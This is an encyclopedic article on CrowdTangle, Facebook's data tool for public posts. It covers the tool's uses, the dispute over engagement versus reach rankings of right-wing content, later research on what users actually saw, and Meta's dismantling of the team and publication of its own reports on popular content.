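# CrowdTangle: Facebook's data tool, the dispute over what it showed, and its shutdown

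## What CrowdTangle was and what it could show, 2011 to 2020

CrowdTangle was a web tool for searching, ranking and following public posts on social media, mainly on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought the company behind it in November 2016, renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and closed the tool on August 14, 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. In January 2021, CrowdTangle was still the main source Facebook offered journalists and researchers for studying patterns on the platform, according to The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021).

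### What the tool counted

CrowdTangle collected data on public posts. For each post, it stored the time of publication, the account that published it, whether it was a video, an image or text, and how many reactions, comments and shares it had at a given moment. On Facebook it followed Pages (the public profiles that businesses, news outlets, celebrities and politicians run), public groups, and the verified profiles of well-known people. In its later years it covered more than 7 million Facebook Pages, groups and profiles, according to CrowdTangle's *About Us*, plus about 2 million Instagram accounts and the busiest parts of Reddit.

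A Page entered the database automatically once it had enough likes, though the threshold varied. Garmur, King and colleagues put it at 110,000 likes in a codebook that CrowdTangle's founders wrote with academics, while later CrowdTangle help pages list 50,000 or 25,000. Users could also add smaller accounts by hand, and the codebook's data included any account that anyone had ever put on a list. Coverage of small Pages therefore depended partly on which ones earlier users had added, which is a reason not to treat the database as a random sample of Facebook.

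People with an account could search these posts by keyword, hashtag or web address and filter the results by country, language, date or type of post. The search also covered text inside images, so it could find memes. A newsroom could keep lists of Pages, compare their performance over time, and get an email or a Slack message when a post on one of them was going viral. "Live Displays" were running streams of posts on a single topic, such as an election. Some of these displays were open to anyone, and so was a browser extension that listed the public accounts that had shared a given link.

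Newsrooms particularly liked CrowdTangle's ranking of "overperforming" posts, which compared a post's numbers with what the same account's posts usually had at the same age. If a local paper's posts typically had 40 reactions, comments and shares after an hour, one with 400 would stand out, even though a celebrity's routine photograph might have 40,000.

CrowdTangle showed a post's engagement, but not its reach or impressions. Engagement is the number of reactions (likes and variants such as "angry" or "sad"), comments and shares that a post receives, which CrowdTangle's help pages also call "interactions". Reach is the number of different people who saw the post at least once. Impressions are the number of times it appeared on a screen, so someone who sees a post three times adds one to its reach and three to its impressions. In *Understanding and Citing CrowdTangle Data*, the tool's guide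 for people quoting its figures, Fan warned users that they could not tell from the data how many people a post had reached, and that a Page's follower count was no substitute. Video was a partial exception, since the tool showed how many views a video had.

CrowdTangle also left out private groups, Stories (posts that vanish after a day), paid ads, posts restricted by age or country, and nearly all personal accounts, even those that posted publicly. It did not show the age, sex or location of the people who responded to a post, or how many people clicked a link. If a Page paid to boost a post, CrowdTangle included the extra engagement in the post's total without marking it as paid. The tool was good for tracking large public accounts but a much weaker guide to what an ordinary user's feed contained.

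### From organizing tool to newsroom dashboard

CrowdTangle's founders originally planned to help progressive nonprofits organize on Facebook. One of them, Brandon Silverman, was a community organizer whose first company, OpenPage Labs, set out to sell groups such as the Sierra Club one place where they could see all the Facebook activity around their cause. He recalled this plan in *Brandon Silverman, ex-Crowdtangle/Facebook*, a Reimagining the Internet podcast interview with Ethan Zuckerman, who had used CrowdTangle in his own research. *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (Kerr, 2024) names Matt Garmur as the other founder and gives 2011 as the founding date.

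The organizing product never took off. Around 2012 or 2013, though, Facebook started putting much more material from publishers into users' feeds, and news sites saw their traffic jump. Editors turned out to want one of the product's features, which showed posts that were doing unusually well. Darrow (2016) reported in *Facebook Bought This Little Startup to Fix a Big News Problem* that by 2016 the Baltimore startup had about $2.2 million in seed funding and customers that included The Washington Post, BuzzFeed and Vox. Darrow also mentioned a use that had little to do with serving publishers, in which CNN Money relied on CrowdTangle to report that a false story about Clinton ballots in an Ohio warehouse had 6.1 million shares.

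Facebook presented the purchase as a service to publishers. VentureBeat's *Facebook buys CrowdTangle, a social analytics tool for publishers* quoted Facebook's statement about finding stories, measuring their performance and identifying influencers. Facebook made the tool free. By March 2017, 520 local newsrooms were using it, 165 of them new since the purchase, according to Poynter (2017). Over the following years, the number of media partners grew from 300 to more than 10,000.

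In 2018 Facebook reduced the prominence of news in the feed, and CrowdTangle lost much of its value as a tool for doing well there. Outside interest in Facebook itself had grown sharply after the 2016 election, according to Platformer's *Everything platforms know about the war but won't tell us*. In *Testimony of Brandon Silverman*, Silverman (2022) told a US Senate subcommittee that his team took on a new mission in 2018, "making Facebook the most transparent social media platform in the world". From 2019 the team brought in academics and fact-checkers as partners.

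Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, argued fairly in 2024 that CrowdTangle "was built for a wholly different purpose" than research, but Facebook supported its use for research after buying it. Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, recalled in Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* that Facebook staff had trained academics to use it and "were very enthusiastic" about their doing so. Facebook's *Helping to Protect the US 2020 Election* (2020), the company's public plan for that year's vote, has a section on CrowdTangle under the heading "Increasing Transparency".

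Silverman's team tripled after the purchase and eventually had more than 50 people. According to Engadget, tens of thousands of researchers, journalists and civil society groups used the tool. World Politics Review's *Facebook Is Still Putting Profits Ahead of Security* described the team as "quasi-independent" inside the company. Until a reorganization in 2021, it was separate from Facebook's integrity team, which works against misinformation, hate speech and other abuse of the platform.

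YouTube and TikTok offered nothing similar. Silverman told the Senate that they gave "almost no functional transparency" into their systems. He was not a neutral judge, but others who had used the tool agreed with him. Zuckerman called TikTok a completely sealed chamber and YouTube very hard to study at scale, because its content is video rather than text. He thought better of Twitter, which let outside programs collect its posts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024), which protested the closure, still rated Meta well ahead of TikTok on transparency.

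### Election officials, newsrooms and fact-checkers

In October 2019 Facebook began offering state election officials in the US their own CrowdTangle displays. Emails in *Facebook Leans on States to Spot Voter Interference*, a September 2020 investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, show that the company wanted to draw on officials' knowledge of their own states. Officials would watch the display and flag any attempt to mislead voters, and Facebook's reviewers would act on it as fast as they could. According to CrowdTangle's *US State Elections 2020 Live Displays*, each of the 50 displays searched for voting terms and showed the newest matching posts in five columns, one each for the Pages of local politicians, government agencies, universities, community groups, and local media.

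Eric Covey, chief of staff to Vermont's secretary of state, immediately noticed that the displays had no category for public posts by the general population. He asked why, writing that much of the false information came from individual users. Facebook's representative cited privacy concerns and told Covey that the company would not add one. The Tech Transparency Project found an example of a post the displays would miss. In August 2020, one user's post of a misleading video about Florida's mail-in ballots had more than 4,200 shares.

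Silverman testified that his team worked with "every single local election board" in the country to find misleading voting information and have it taken down. The emails describe a much narrower effort, with accounts for state authorities. Silverman didn't say how many posts officials reported or Facebook removed, so the episode is better evidence of how Facebook wanted people to use CrowdTangle than of how much the tool achieved.

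Most of the evidence for how CrowdTangle was used in the Philippines is Silverman's own account. He told the Senate that Rappler, Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa's news site, used it ahead of national elections to identify accounts spreading disinformation and breaking Facebook's rules. He cited a Rappler investigation of Marcos propaganda on social media. He also said that after a typhoon in 2016, one of the country's largest news outlets showed CrowdTangle dashboards on national television every night so people could see where to find help.

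When COVID-19 spread in 2020, the CrowdTangle team set up public displays of posts about the pandemic for almost every country. Silverman testified that hundreds of fact-checking organizations worked with CrowdTangle and used it to find false claims while they were still spreading. Journalists did the same, and he said at least one viral video about fake cures came to light only because reporters outside the company were using the tool. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism says CrowdTangle was integral to its series on pandemic misinformation. Fact-checkers could not, however, sort posts by whether anyone had already checked them. Facebook displayed fact-check labels publicly on posts, but Silverman told Platformer that his team had tried and failed to add them to CrowdTangle.

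Facebook officials also recommended CrowdTangle for use during the pandemic. In March 2020 one of them, vice president Will Castleberry, encouraged state attorneys general to use it to track "some of the most seen content about coronavirus". His wording blurred a distinction drawn carefully in the help pages, because apart from video views, the tool had no data on what anyone had seen.

### Measuring removals around January 6, 2021

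In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), based at New York University and in France, put CrowdTangle to its most inventive use, one that nobody had designed it for. They used it to study how quickly Facebook took down news publishers' posts around the attack on the US Capitol, and whether it did so soon enough to matter. This was difficult because CrowdTangle kept no record of removals. When a post disappeared from Facebook, it disappeared from CrowdTangle too after a delay, so a later search would return only the posts that were still up.

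Researchers could overcome this by collecting data repeatedly. For an earlier study of misinformation, Edelson's group had pulled data on 2,551 US news publishers every day from August 10, 2020 to January 18, 2021, through CrowdTangle's API (an interface that lets a program request data in bulk). One daily run gathered new posts, and another updated the engagement figures for at least the previous two weeks of posts. In September 2021 the researchers checked which posts were still available. Any post that was in the earlier data but missing in September had been removed or hidden from the public, and the researchers could date its removal to within about a day from the last daily run that contained it.

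The data set held just over 2 million posts from December 14, 2020 to January 15, 2021. Of these, 10,811 had disappeared, about a third of them because 14 entire Pages had disappeared. In the weeks before the attack, the median removed post was last visible 21 hours after publication. That is fast by most standards, but 78 percent of ordinary Facebook posts received at least four fifths of their lifetime engagement within a day.

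The researchers estimated how much engagement each removal prevented by averaging how engagement grew on surviving posts from the same Page and counting the growth that came after the removed post was last seen. They tested the method on 10,000 posts whose real totals they knew, treating them as if they had been deleted, and the predicted combined total was within 5 percent of the real one. By this estimate, removals before the attack prevented about 21 percent of the engagement the posts would otherwise have had. On January 11 Facebook announced that it would remove content containing the slogan "Stop the Steal", and much older posts began disappearing the next day. Removals in those days that came more than 30 hours after publication prevented 0.6 percent of the posts' expected engagement.

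CrowdTangle could not show who had removed a post, so the researchers had to infer that it was usually Facebook. Their best evidence is that removed posts had stayed up for 2.7 days on average, while those from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which confirmed that it deletes its own posts when a child is found, had stayed up for 7.3 days. Removals also slowed abruptly about 30 hours after publication across many Pages, which would be odd if hundreds of publishers were each deleting posts for their own reasons. This evidence seems convincing for most of the posts, though not for any particular one. The method also missed many posts that were published and removed between daily runs, and everything that Facebook blocked before publication.

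Even here, CrowdTangle could not show how many people had seen a post. Goldstein and colleagues counted 10.9 million reactions, comments and shares on the removed posts, but they could only make a reasonable guess that millions of people had seen them.

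## The daily top-ten lists and the argument over engagement and reach

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, started a Twitter account called @FacebooksTop10. Each day it used CrowdTangle data to list the sources of the ten link posts with the most engagement, and right-wing commentators usually held most of the places. Facebook executives objected that the lists showed how much people reacted to posts rather than how many people saw them, and that a ranking by reach would look much more mainstream. They were largely right, but outsiders couldn't check this at the time.

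### How Roose made the lists

Roose wanted a leaderboard of news across all of Facebook. In The New York Times' *Here's a Look Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (2021), he wrote that the closest he could get was a "kludgey workaround" using CrowdTangle's search feature. He searched for link posts (posts linking to sites outside Facebook) by US Pages over the previous 24 hours and sorted them by engagement. He ranked individual posts, so one Page could take several places on the list.

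On the list for July 13, 2021, which Nieman Lab reprinted, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro came first, third, sixth and ninth. The evangelist Franklin Graham was second, the conservative group ForAmerica fifth and Fox News eighth. The other places went to TheGrio, a news site for Black Americans; a Page called Top13; and Robert Reich, a liberal former labor secretary. The list included no engagement figures, so readers couldn't tell how far ahead of Reich's post Shapiro's top post was.

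Roose acknowledged that link posts and engagement were imperfect measures of news and popularity, respectively, and that CrowdTangle's data had other limits. The link filter left out photos, memes and videos uploaded directly to Facebook. "US" described the Page, and CrowdTangle did not show where the Page's audience was.

The account gained more than 35,000 followers. Conservatives enjoyed seeing their pundits beat the mainstream press, while liberals shared the lists to mock the claim that Facebook censored the right. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, made the same point at a hearing.

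### The September 2020 emails

Facebook executives checked the lists and found them accurate. They discussed starting a rival Twitter account with more balanced lists from internal data, but never did. Instead, several of them, including John Hegeman, the head of News Feed, argued with Roose on Twitter.

The argument inside the company peaked around September 2020, when The Economist used CrowdTangle data to argue that Facebook gave a distorted view of American news. In that data, Fox News and Breitbart had more engagement than any other American news site. John Pinette, Facebook's vice president of global communications, emailed the article to other executives with the subject line "The trouble with CrowdTangle". The New York Times published parts of the replies. Nick Clegg complained that "our own tools are helping journos to consolidate the wrong narrative". David Ginsberg, vice president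 of choice and competition, predicted that if Donald Trump won in November, critics would blame a Facebook echo chamber. Fidji Simo, who ran the Facebook app, feared "one of the worst narratives for us".

Several executives suggested adding reach data to CrowdTangle so that reporters would cite it instead. Brandon Silverman, CrowdTangle's chief executive, replied that his team had already tested this and found, among other problems, that false and misleading stories rose to the top of the reach rankings too. "Reach leaderboard isn't a total win from a comms point of view," he wrote. The Times gave no figures from the test, so it is unclear how many false stories appeared or how high they ranked. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that publishing reach data would have made Facebook look as good as his colleagues hoped.

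Alex Schultz, Facebook's chief marketing officer and vice president of analytics, wanted the company to publish its own reports on popular content. He wrote that giving people more data to search for themselves would lead to "different, exciting, negative stories".

Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Roose that Schultz and the others had been discussing how to correct misrepresentations of CrowdTangle's data, not planning to kill the tool. His account fits the emails that the Times quoted, none of which proposes closing CrowdTangle. But Schultz was worried about more than misreadings. He expected more data of any kind to bring more bad press. Brian Boland, a vice president who had overseen CrowdTangle and wanted Facebook to share more, said executives had worried more about how the data made the company look than about whether it was accurate. Neither Boland nor Roose was a detached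 observer, since Boland had lost this argument and Roose was writing about his own lists.

The people who ran the feed also paid attention to the lists. In 2021 Hegeman asked a team to work out how changes to the ranking formula would alter the top ten, according to two people who knew of the project. Osborne said the experiment was not prompted by a wish to change the lists.

### Schultz's case for reach

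On November 10, 2020, a week after the US election, Schultz made Facebook's case publicly in *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (2020). His central claim was "Engagement does not predict reach." Besides likes and comments, Facebook's ranking system used other signals to decide what to show people, such as surveys in which users said whether a post had been worth their time. A post could therefore attract a lot of comments without reaching many people.

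Schultz also objected to the link filter because Pages publish more than link posts. When he ranked US Pages by engagement on all their posts, Joe Biden, the liberal Page Occupy Democrats and Donald Trump entered the top ten, while Ben Shapiro and USA Patriots for Donald Trump dropped out. His criticism was fair, and outsiders could test it with CrowdTangle. But the newcomers he named made the list more balanced between left and right without making it less political.

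He also said that posts by Pages were a minority of activity on Facebook, though he didn't say how small. CrowdTangle left out nearly all personal accounts, so its rankings couldn't describe a whole feed.

Schultz estimated that political content made up about 6 percent of what people in the US saw on Facebook. He added that posting had increased twice as much for Halloween as for Election Day. In a November 2022 update, the company put the political share at less than 3 percent. These figures are averages over all users and don't measure which political sources did best. Right-wing Pages could still dominate political content even if it was a small part of the feed.

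Schultz then published two rankings by reach for the week after the last presidential debate. The names in the last two rows below come from Axios' *Facebook says 6% of the content its users see is political*.

| Ranking | What it measured | Who appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Roose, July 13, 2021 | Engagement on single link posts by US Pages | Ben Shapiro (four times), Franklin Graham, TheGrio, ForAmerica, Top13, Fox News, Robert Reich |
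| Schultz, all posts | Total engagement on each US Page's posts | Joe Biden, Occupy Democrats and Donald Trump among the ten |
| Schultz, Pages by reach, October 23–29, 2020 | People who saw any post by the Page | The Dodo, Rick Lax, Steve Harvey, AARP, Justin Flom, Donald Trump, Tasty, Fox News, Delish, Memes |
| Schultz, publishers by reach, same week | People who saw a link to the site | CNN, Fox News, NBC News, The Washington Post, The New York Times, CBS News, New York Post, USA Today, People, NPR |

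Five of the ten Pages with the widest reach were about animals, magic or food. Trump and Fox News were also among the ten, but Shapiro was on neither reach list.

### How two posts can swap places

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a partisan commentator and a national newspaper each post a link.

| Post (invented figures) | Reach | Engagement | Engagement per 100 people reached |
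|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator's link | 200,000 | 30,000 | 15 |
| Newspaper's link | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

A post's engagement is its reach multiplied by its rate of response. The newspaper reaches ten times as many people as the commentator, but the commentator's audience responds at thirty times the rate, so the commentator gets three times the engagement. The commentator would therefore rank above the newspaper on Roose's list and below it on a list ranked by reach.

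How often this happens on Facebook depends on how closely engagement and reach are related. Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, tested this on 130,448 news links that circulated widely in the US between 2017 and 2022. Their data came from Meta, which estimated how many people saw and shared each link and added random noise to protect privacy. Shares and views had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Shares therefore predicted reach rather well, so Schultz's claim, taken literally, was wrong, at least for popular links.

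He was closer to the truth about the kind of link that filled Roose's lists. Giglietto and Marino scored how partisan each link's sharers were, on the left or the right, and then compared links with equal shares, clicks and ratings for journalistic standards. A link whose sharers were one standard deviation more partisan had about 2.3 million fewer views, compared with an average of 15.3 million views per link. Engagement lists therefore tended to make strongly partisan links look more widely seen than they were.

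Facebook may have caused some of that gap. It was widest, at about 2.9 million views, from July to September 2020, when the executives' argument peaked. Giglietto and Marino infer that Facebook was deliberately limiting the reach of partisan links, since the tendency of like-minded people to cluster together would not change so abruptly. That seems plausible, though the pandemic and the campaign were also changing what people posted and read. If Giglietto and Marino are right, Schultz's reach lists partly reflected Facebook's decisions about what to show.

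Engagement may also be worth looking at for its own sake. In Nieman Lab's *How much political news do people see on Facebook?* (2020), Laura Hazard Owen pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg had justified cutting news from the feed in 2018 by saying he wanted content that got people interacting. She wrote that it was "a little rich" for the company to play engagement down two years later. Robyn Caplan, a researcher at Data & Society, similarly criticized Facebook in CJR's *Facebook transparency report turns out to be anything but*. She said Facebook had once promoted engagement as the most important measure, and had moved to reach because engagement showed its user base getting older and more right-wing. Her claim about age needed evidence from outside CrowdTangle.

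### What outsiders could check

A Page's owner could see that Page's reach, but only Facebook's staff could compare reach across Pages. Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy* suggested that, besides protecting its image, the company may have feared that more information about how posts spread would help people manipulate the system. Outsiders had to trust Schultz's lists or find another way to see what appeared in people's feeds.

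In October 2020, Owen paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 75 cents each to answer a survey and send her screenshots of the first ten posts in their Facebook feeds. Of 306 responses, 173 were usable, which gave her 1,730 posts. Fifty-four percent of the participants had no news in their ten posts, even under a generous definition of news and in a month when the president caught COVID-19. She classed 141 posts, or 8 percent, as political, close to Schultz's 6 percent. One came from Donald Trump and one from Dan Bongino, a right-wing pundit who appeared regularly on Roose's lists.

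Mainstream outlets supplied most of the serious news, but Fox News, the pro-Trump One America News Network and the conservative site The Western Journal were also among the ten most common sources. Owen's ranking fell somewhere between Facebook's reach list and Roose's engagement lists. She warned that her sample was much too small to settle the question. The Western Journal made her top ten with only four stories, and her participants were mostly under 45 and leaned liberal. The survey is better evidence that political posts were scarce than of which outlets were most common.

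Rankings of what people see on Facebook can also change depending on whether they measure reach, the number of people who saw a site's links, or impressions, the number of times those links appeared. The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) compared the two using feeds shared automatically by a national panel of paid volunteers. It covered July to September 2021, a period for which Facebook had published its own list of the most-viewed sites. Ranking sites by reach, as Facebook did, produced results similar to the company's. When sites were ranked by impressions instead, The Daily Wire, which publishes Shapiro, rose 135 places to ninth, and The Western Journal rose 196 places to thirteenth.

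Articles from the right-wing site Newsmax appeared 1,065 times in three months in the feed of one panelist, a 58-year-old woman in New Mexico. She counted once in a reach ranking, the same as someone who saw a single Newsmax link. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's report was meant to show what the most people saw, not what appeared most often.

Ranking by impressions also helped outlets that aren't right-wing. MSNBC rose 52 places and The New York Times six, partly because news sites publish many articles a day. A few heavy readers in a panel can also change a site's rank a lot. But The Markup's figures show that a list ranked by reach doesn't show how often a smaller audience sees the same source, which matters a great deal if the concern is echo chambers.

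### The 2023 study of what users saw

In his 2020 post, Schultz promised that university researchers would study the election with Facebook's own data. He hoped the first papers would appear in 2021, but they came out in July 2023. The one most relevant to this dispute was *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, by Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues, published in Science. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes its design. The researchers used aggregated data on 208 million US adults whose political leaning Facebook could estimate. They tracked about 640,000 political news links from 35,000 sites between September 1, 2020 and February 1, 2021.

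For each link, the researchers compared three audiences: people who could have seen it because a friend, Page or group of theirs had posted it, people who saw it in their feed, and people who clicked or responded. This let them separate reach from engagement, which CrowdTangle's users could not do.

The researchers measured political separation with an index that runs from 0, if liberals and conservatives see exactly the same sources, to 1, if they share none. It takes the conservative share of the audience for the sources a typical conservative sees and subtracts the same share for the sources a typical liberal sees. In a made-up example, shares of 70 percent and 35 percent would give an index of 0.35. The researchers found an index of about that size when they grouped links by website.

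Far more sites and stories had almost entirely conservative audiences than almost entirely liberal ones. Posts from Pages and groups separated conservative and liberal users more than posts from friends did, and Roose had been ranking Pages. Of the links that Facebook's fact-checking partners had judged to be misinformation, 97 percent had a mainly conservative audience, Lazer said in Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*.

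These political news links were only 3.9 percent of everything US adults saw on Facebook during the period. The study left out links with 100 shares or fewer. It also left out political posts without a link, such as memes and videos, which was one of the main limitations of Roose's lists too.

A companion study in Nature looked at all kinds of content. *The 2020 election on Facebook*, an article from CITAP, a research center with a member on the project, reports that the median user got 50.4 percent of what they saw from politically like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from the other side. Iyer reports that only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources.

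The main published criticism was a letter to Science, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (Messing, 2023), which disputed the claim that Facebook's ranking of the feed had driven liberals and conservatives further apart. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who had worked at Facebook, pointed out that grouping links by website hides a lot of partisanship, because a site like YouTube carries material from both extremes. When the researchers analyzed individual links instead, the separation between liberals and conservatives was higher, but about the same before and after ranking. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that ranking did increase separation for posts from friends and Pages, and reduced it for posts from groups. They also said the cluster of sources with purely conservative audiences grew after ranking.

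Messing seems right that the study doesn't show a clear overall effect of ranking. He did not dispute that the cluster existed, and in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), a longer version of his critique, he accepted that Facebook had a substantial right-wing echo chamber where misinformation thrived.

Two further criticisms apply to the whole project. First, Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw data. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who monitored the work, judged the studies rigorous but wrote that "independence by permission is not independent at all". Second, Facebook had 63 emergency measures in place around the election, so the study may understate how much misinformation people saw in ordinary months. Giglietto and Marino cite research showing that the measures cut views of misinformation by at least 24 percent before the company reversed them by March 2021.

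### Being an echo chamber and containing one

In September 2020 Zuckerberg told Axios that the idea of Facebook as a right-wing echo chamber was "just wrong". Roose partly agreed in his 2021 column. He wrote that Facebook as a whole was not a right-wing echo chamber but contained one, in which a loyal audience liked and shared posts from right-wing Pages at an extraordinary rate.

The 2023 research supports this distinction. Political news was a small part of what people saw, and most users were not confined to sources that shared their politics, but a large set of sources reached almost only conservatives. Roose's lists were accurate about engagement, and the conclusion he drew held up, but he could not have established it from CrowdTangle alone. An echo chamber depends on what else its members see, which a list of popular posts doesn't show, so confirming his conclusion required Facebook's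 private data.

Many people who shared the lists were less careful than Roose, and Silverman came to feel some of his former colleagues' irritation. In his 2022 Senate testimony, he complained that data had been "misinterpreted to create a misleading narrative" that prominent news outlets had repeated for months, and he cited a Business Insider story about the right-wing echo chamber dispute in a footnote. But he disagreed with Schultz about the remedy, telling Platformer that while at Facebook he had argued for responding to frustrating analysis with more analysis, not less.

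## The breakup of the team and the two departures, 2020 to 2022

Brian Boland, the Facebook vice president responsible for CrowdTangle, left in November 2020 after 11 years at the company. In July 2021 he told The New York Times that he had left mainly because Facebook's most senior leaders did not want to invest in understanding the effects of their core products or give outsiders the data to do that work. He said people at the company had liked CrowdTangle's transparency "until it became a problem and created press cycles Facebook didn't like".

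Boland gave a Senate committee a fuller account in *Testimony of Brian Thomas Boland* (September 2022). He wrote that he was finally convinced to leave because safety work "remained small and siloed" despite growing evidence that the News Feed might be causing harm around the world. By "siloed" he meant that one specialist team dealt with safety while the engineers who built the products hardly thought about it. Facebook rated employees twice a year, mostly on the growth of their product, and its standard product tests measured engagement and revenue but not safety.

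Boland contrasted this with Facebook's move to mobile phones. Mark Zuckerberg had sent away the first team that came to a product review without a mobile design, and every team after that brought one. Boland also complained that Facebook had spent $50 billion on share buybacks over a period when it claimed to have spent $13 billion on safety. But he said the company was short of engineers rather than money, so the mobile example is better evidence of its priorities.

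One turning point for Boland was the summer of 2020, when he saw the country's political and racial divisions reflected in CrowdTangle's data. He testified that the company tried to discredit the data and rejected "strong internal proposals" for more openness, though he didn't describe the proposals. He conceded that the resistance was understandable in some ways, since no law required Facebook to share anything and sharing often brought bad press.

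### The April 2021 reorganization

In April 2021 Brandon Silverman, CrowdTangle's chief executive, told dozens of employees on a video call that Facebook was breaking up the team. The tool would move under the integrity team, some employees would go to other divisions, and Silverman would no longer manage the work day to day. By July he was taking time off and had no clearly defined role.

Facebook said it wanted to integrate CrowdTangle with its other transparency tools, not weaken it. Joe Osborne, its spokesman, said the company was developing "a more comprehensive strategy" for building on this work. The move made some sense in theory, because the integrity team was looking for the same kinds of abuse that outsiders were finding with CrowdTangle. But development of the tool seems to have stopped at about the same time. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle*,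 users said in the summer of 2022 that they had seen no update for 16 months, which would put the last one in the spring of 2021.

Silverman gave inconsistent dates for these events in his written Senate testimony of May 2022. He first said that Facebook disbanded the team in the spring of 2020, then that the work "came crashing down in May of 2021", and later that the internal debate that led to the breakup took place in October 2021. The first date must be wrong, because he was still answering executives' emails as CrowdTangle's chief executive in September 2020. The October date can't be right either, because his footnote for the debate cites the Times column of July 2021. April 2021 is the best-supported date for the breakup, because the Times published it within three months, after interviewing more than a dozen current and former employees.

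Silverman's last day at Facebook was October 8, 2021, according to a profile excerpted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *A Former Facebook Executive Pushes to Open Social Media's 'Black Boxes'*. He told the Senate that the debate over transparency had eventually led to his departure. The timing may also have had an ordinary financial explanation, as the profile compares him to other founders who sell to a Silicon Valley giant and leave once their shares vest. By then, everyone on his team of more than 50 had either moved to other projects or left the company.

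### The first Widely Viewed Content Report

The executives who had won the argument wanted Facebook to publish its own reports on popular content. In these reports, Facebook chose the topic, the dates and the accounts to compare, and outsiders saw only the results. CrowdTangle let reporters make those choices themselves.

The first Widely Viewed Content Report came out on August 18, 2021, and covered April to June. It listed the 20 domains, links, Pages and posts that the most people in the US had seen in their News Feed, excluding ads. Anna Stepanov, a director of product management, called the data "a complement" to CrowdTangle in the company's announcement, *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*. Stepanov wrote that 57 percent of the posts people saw came from family and friends. Posts with links accounted for less than 13 percent of views, and the most-viewed news domains for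 only 0.31 percent.

Some entries on the lists were strange. The top link, with 87.2 million viewers, was an alumni website for the Green Bay Packers football team, followed by an online hemp business, according to DesignTAXI. The top post, with more than 80.6 million views, was a picture full of letters with a claim that the first three words readers spotted would reveal their "reality", Verdict (2021) reported. Engadget noted that the lists did not include Ben Shapiro, Dan Bongino, Fox News or Newsmax, all regulars in CrowdTangle's engagement rankings.

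Ethan Zuckerman, by then at the University of Massachusetts, thought most of the top posts looked like spam and told CJR that he would have made a student redo the analysis. He was criticizing Facebook's methods, but the count could also have been correct, with spam really reaching a lot of people. Outsiders had no way to tell which. Meta acknowledges in the current guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report* that no external party has analyzed the figures. It counts a view whenever a post fills at least half the screen for a quarter of a second, a low threshold for having seen something. Meta later corrected a bug that had sometimes counted email addresses as links.

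### The report Facebook held back

Two days after the release, the New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared a similar report for January to March and decided not to publish it. The article, *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, drew on leaked internal emails in which executives, including Alex Schultz, the chief marketing officer, debated whether the report would cause a public relations problem.

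The most-viewed link in the shelved report was a news story about a Florida doctor. Its headline said that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that federal health officials were investigating why. The Chicago Tribune had republished the story from the South Florida Sun Sentinel, and nearly 54 million US accounts saw the Tribune's link. The Times used CrowdTangle to find that six of the link's 20 biggest sharers were public Pages that regularly posted anti-vaccination material.

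The story was accurate, though some coverage called it misinformation. It noted from the start that no one had found a connection between the vaccine and the death, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021). The medical examiner later said there wasn't enough evidence to decide whether the vaccine had contributed, and far fewer people on Facebook saw that update. The article broke none of Facebook's rules, but its headline was useful to anti-vaccination campaigners.

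The second awkward entry in the shelved report was Trending World, a Page run by The Epoch Times, a newspaper that had promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. It was the 19th most widely seen Page in the country, with 81.4 million viewers, just behind Fox News with 81.7 million. But most of the top links were as harmless as those in the published report, including recipe sites and stories about UNICEF.

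Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said the company had held the report back because "there were key fixes to the system we wanted to make". He said Schultz had argued for publishing it but eventually agreed to wait. On August 21, the day after the Times story, Stone announced that Facebook would release the report after all. "We're guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company," he wrote, and he called the criticism "not unfair".

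Stone didn't say in these statements what the fixes were. He had also told the Times that Facebook wanted to make them because it "knew the attention it would garner", so his explanation doesn't really contradict the emails. Facebook withheld a whole report and then published one on a different quarter, so CJR was wrong when it called it suspicious that only the vaccine story had been removed. But the episode shows the weakness of the new policy, because without a leak nobody outside the company would have known that the first report existed. It also showed that rankings by reach could embarrass Facebook too, as Silverman had warned in September 2020.

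### Boland's objection to national totals

Boland told the Times that nobody could trust a report that a company had curated to counter a press narrative. His objection in Senate testimony would apply even if the numbers were correct. He argued that national figures describe what is widespread, while the danger comes from "pockets of people" who see far more harmful material than everyone else.

He wanted companies to report the 99th percentile, or "p99". For hate speech, Facebook would rank its users by how much of it appeared in their feeds and report the figure for the person who saw more of it than 99 percent of users.

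Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each see 1,000 posts in a month. If 980 see one hateful post each and the other 20 see 100 each, the average is about three per person and the 99th percentile is 100. If the 980 see none the next month and the 20 see 120 each, the average falls to 2.4, which looks like progress, but the 99th percentile rises to 120.

Boland also pointed out that if Facebook could reach 222 million people in the US, the top 1 percent would still be 2.2 million people.

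The Widely Viewed Content Report ranks items by their total number of viewers rather than by an average, but Boland's objection still applies. Trending World came 19th with 81.4 million viewers, so a Page that 2.2 million people saw every day would fall far short of making the list.

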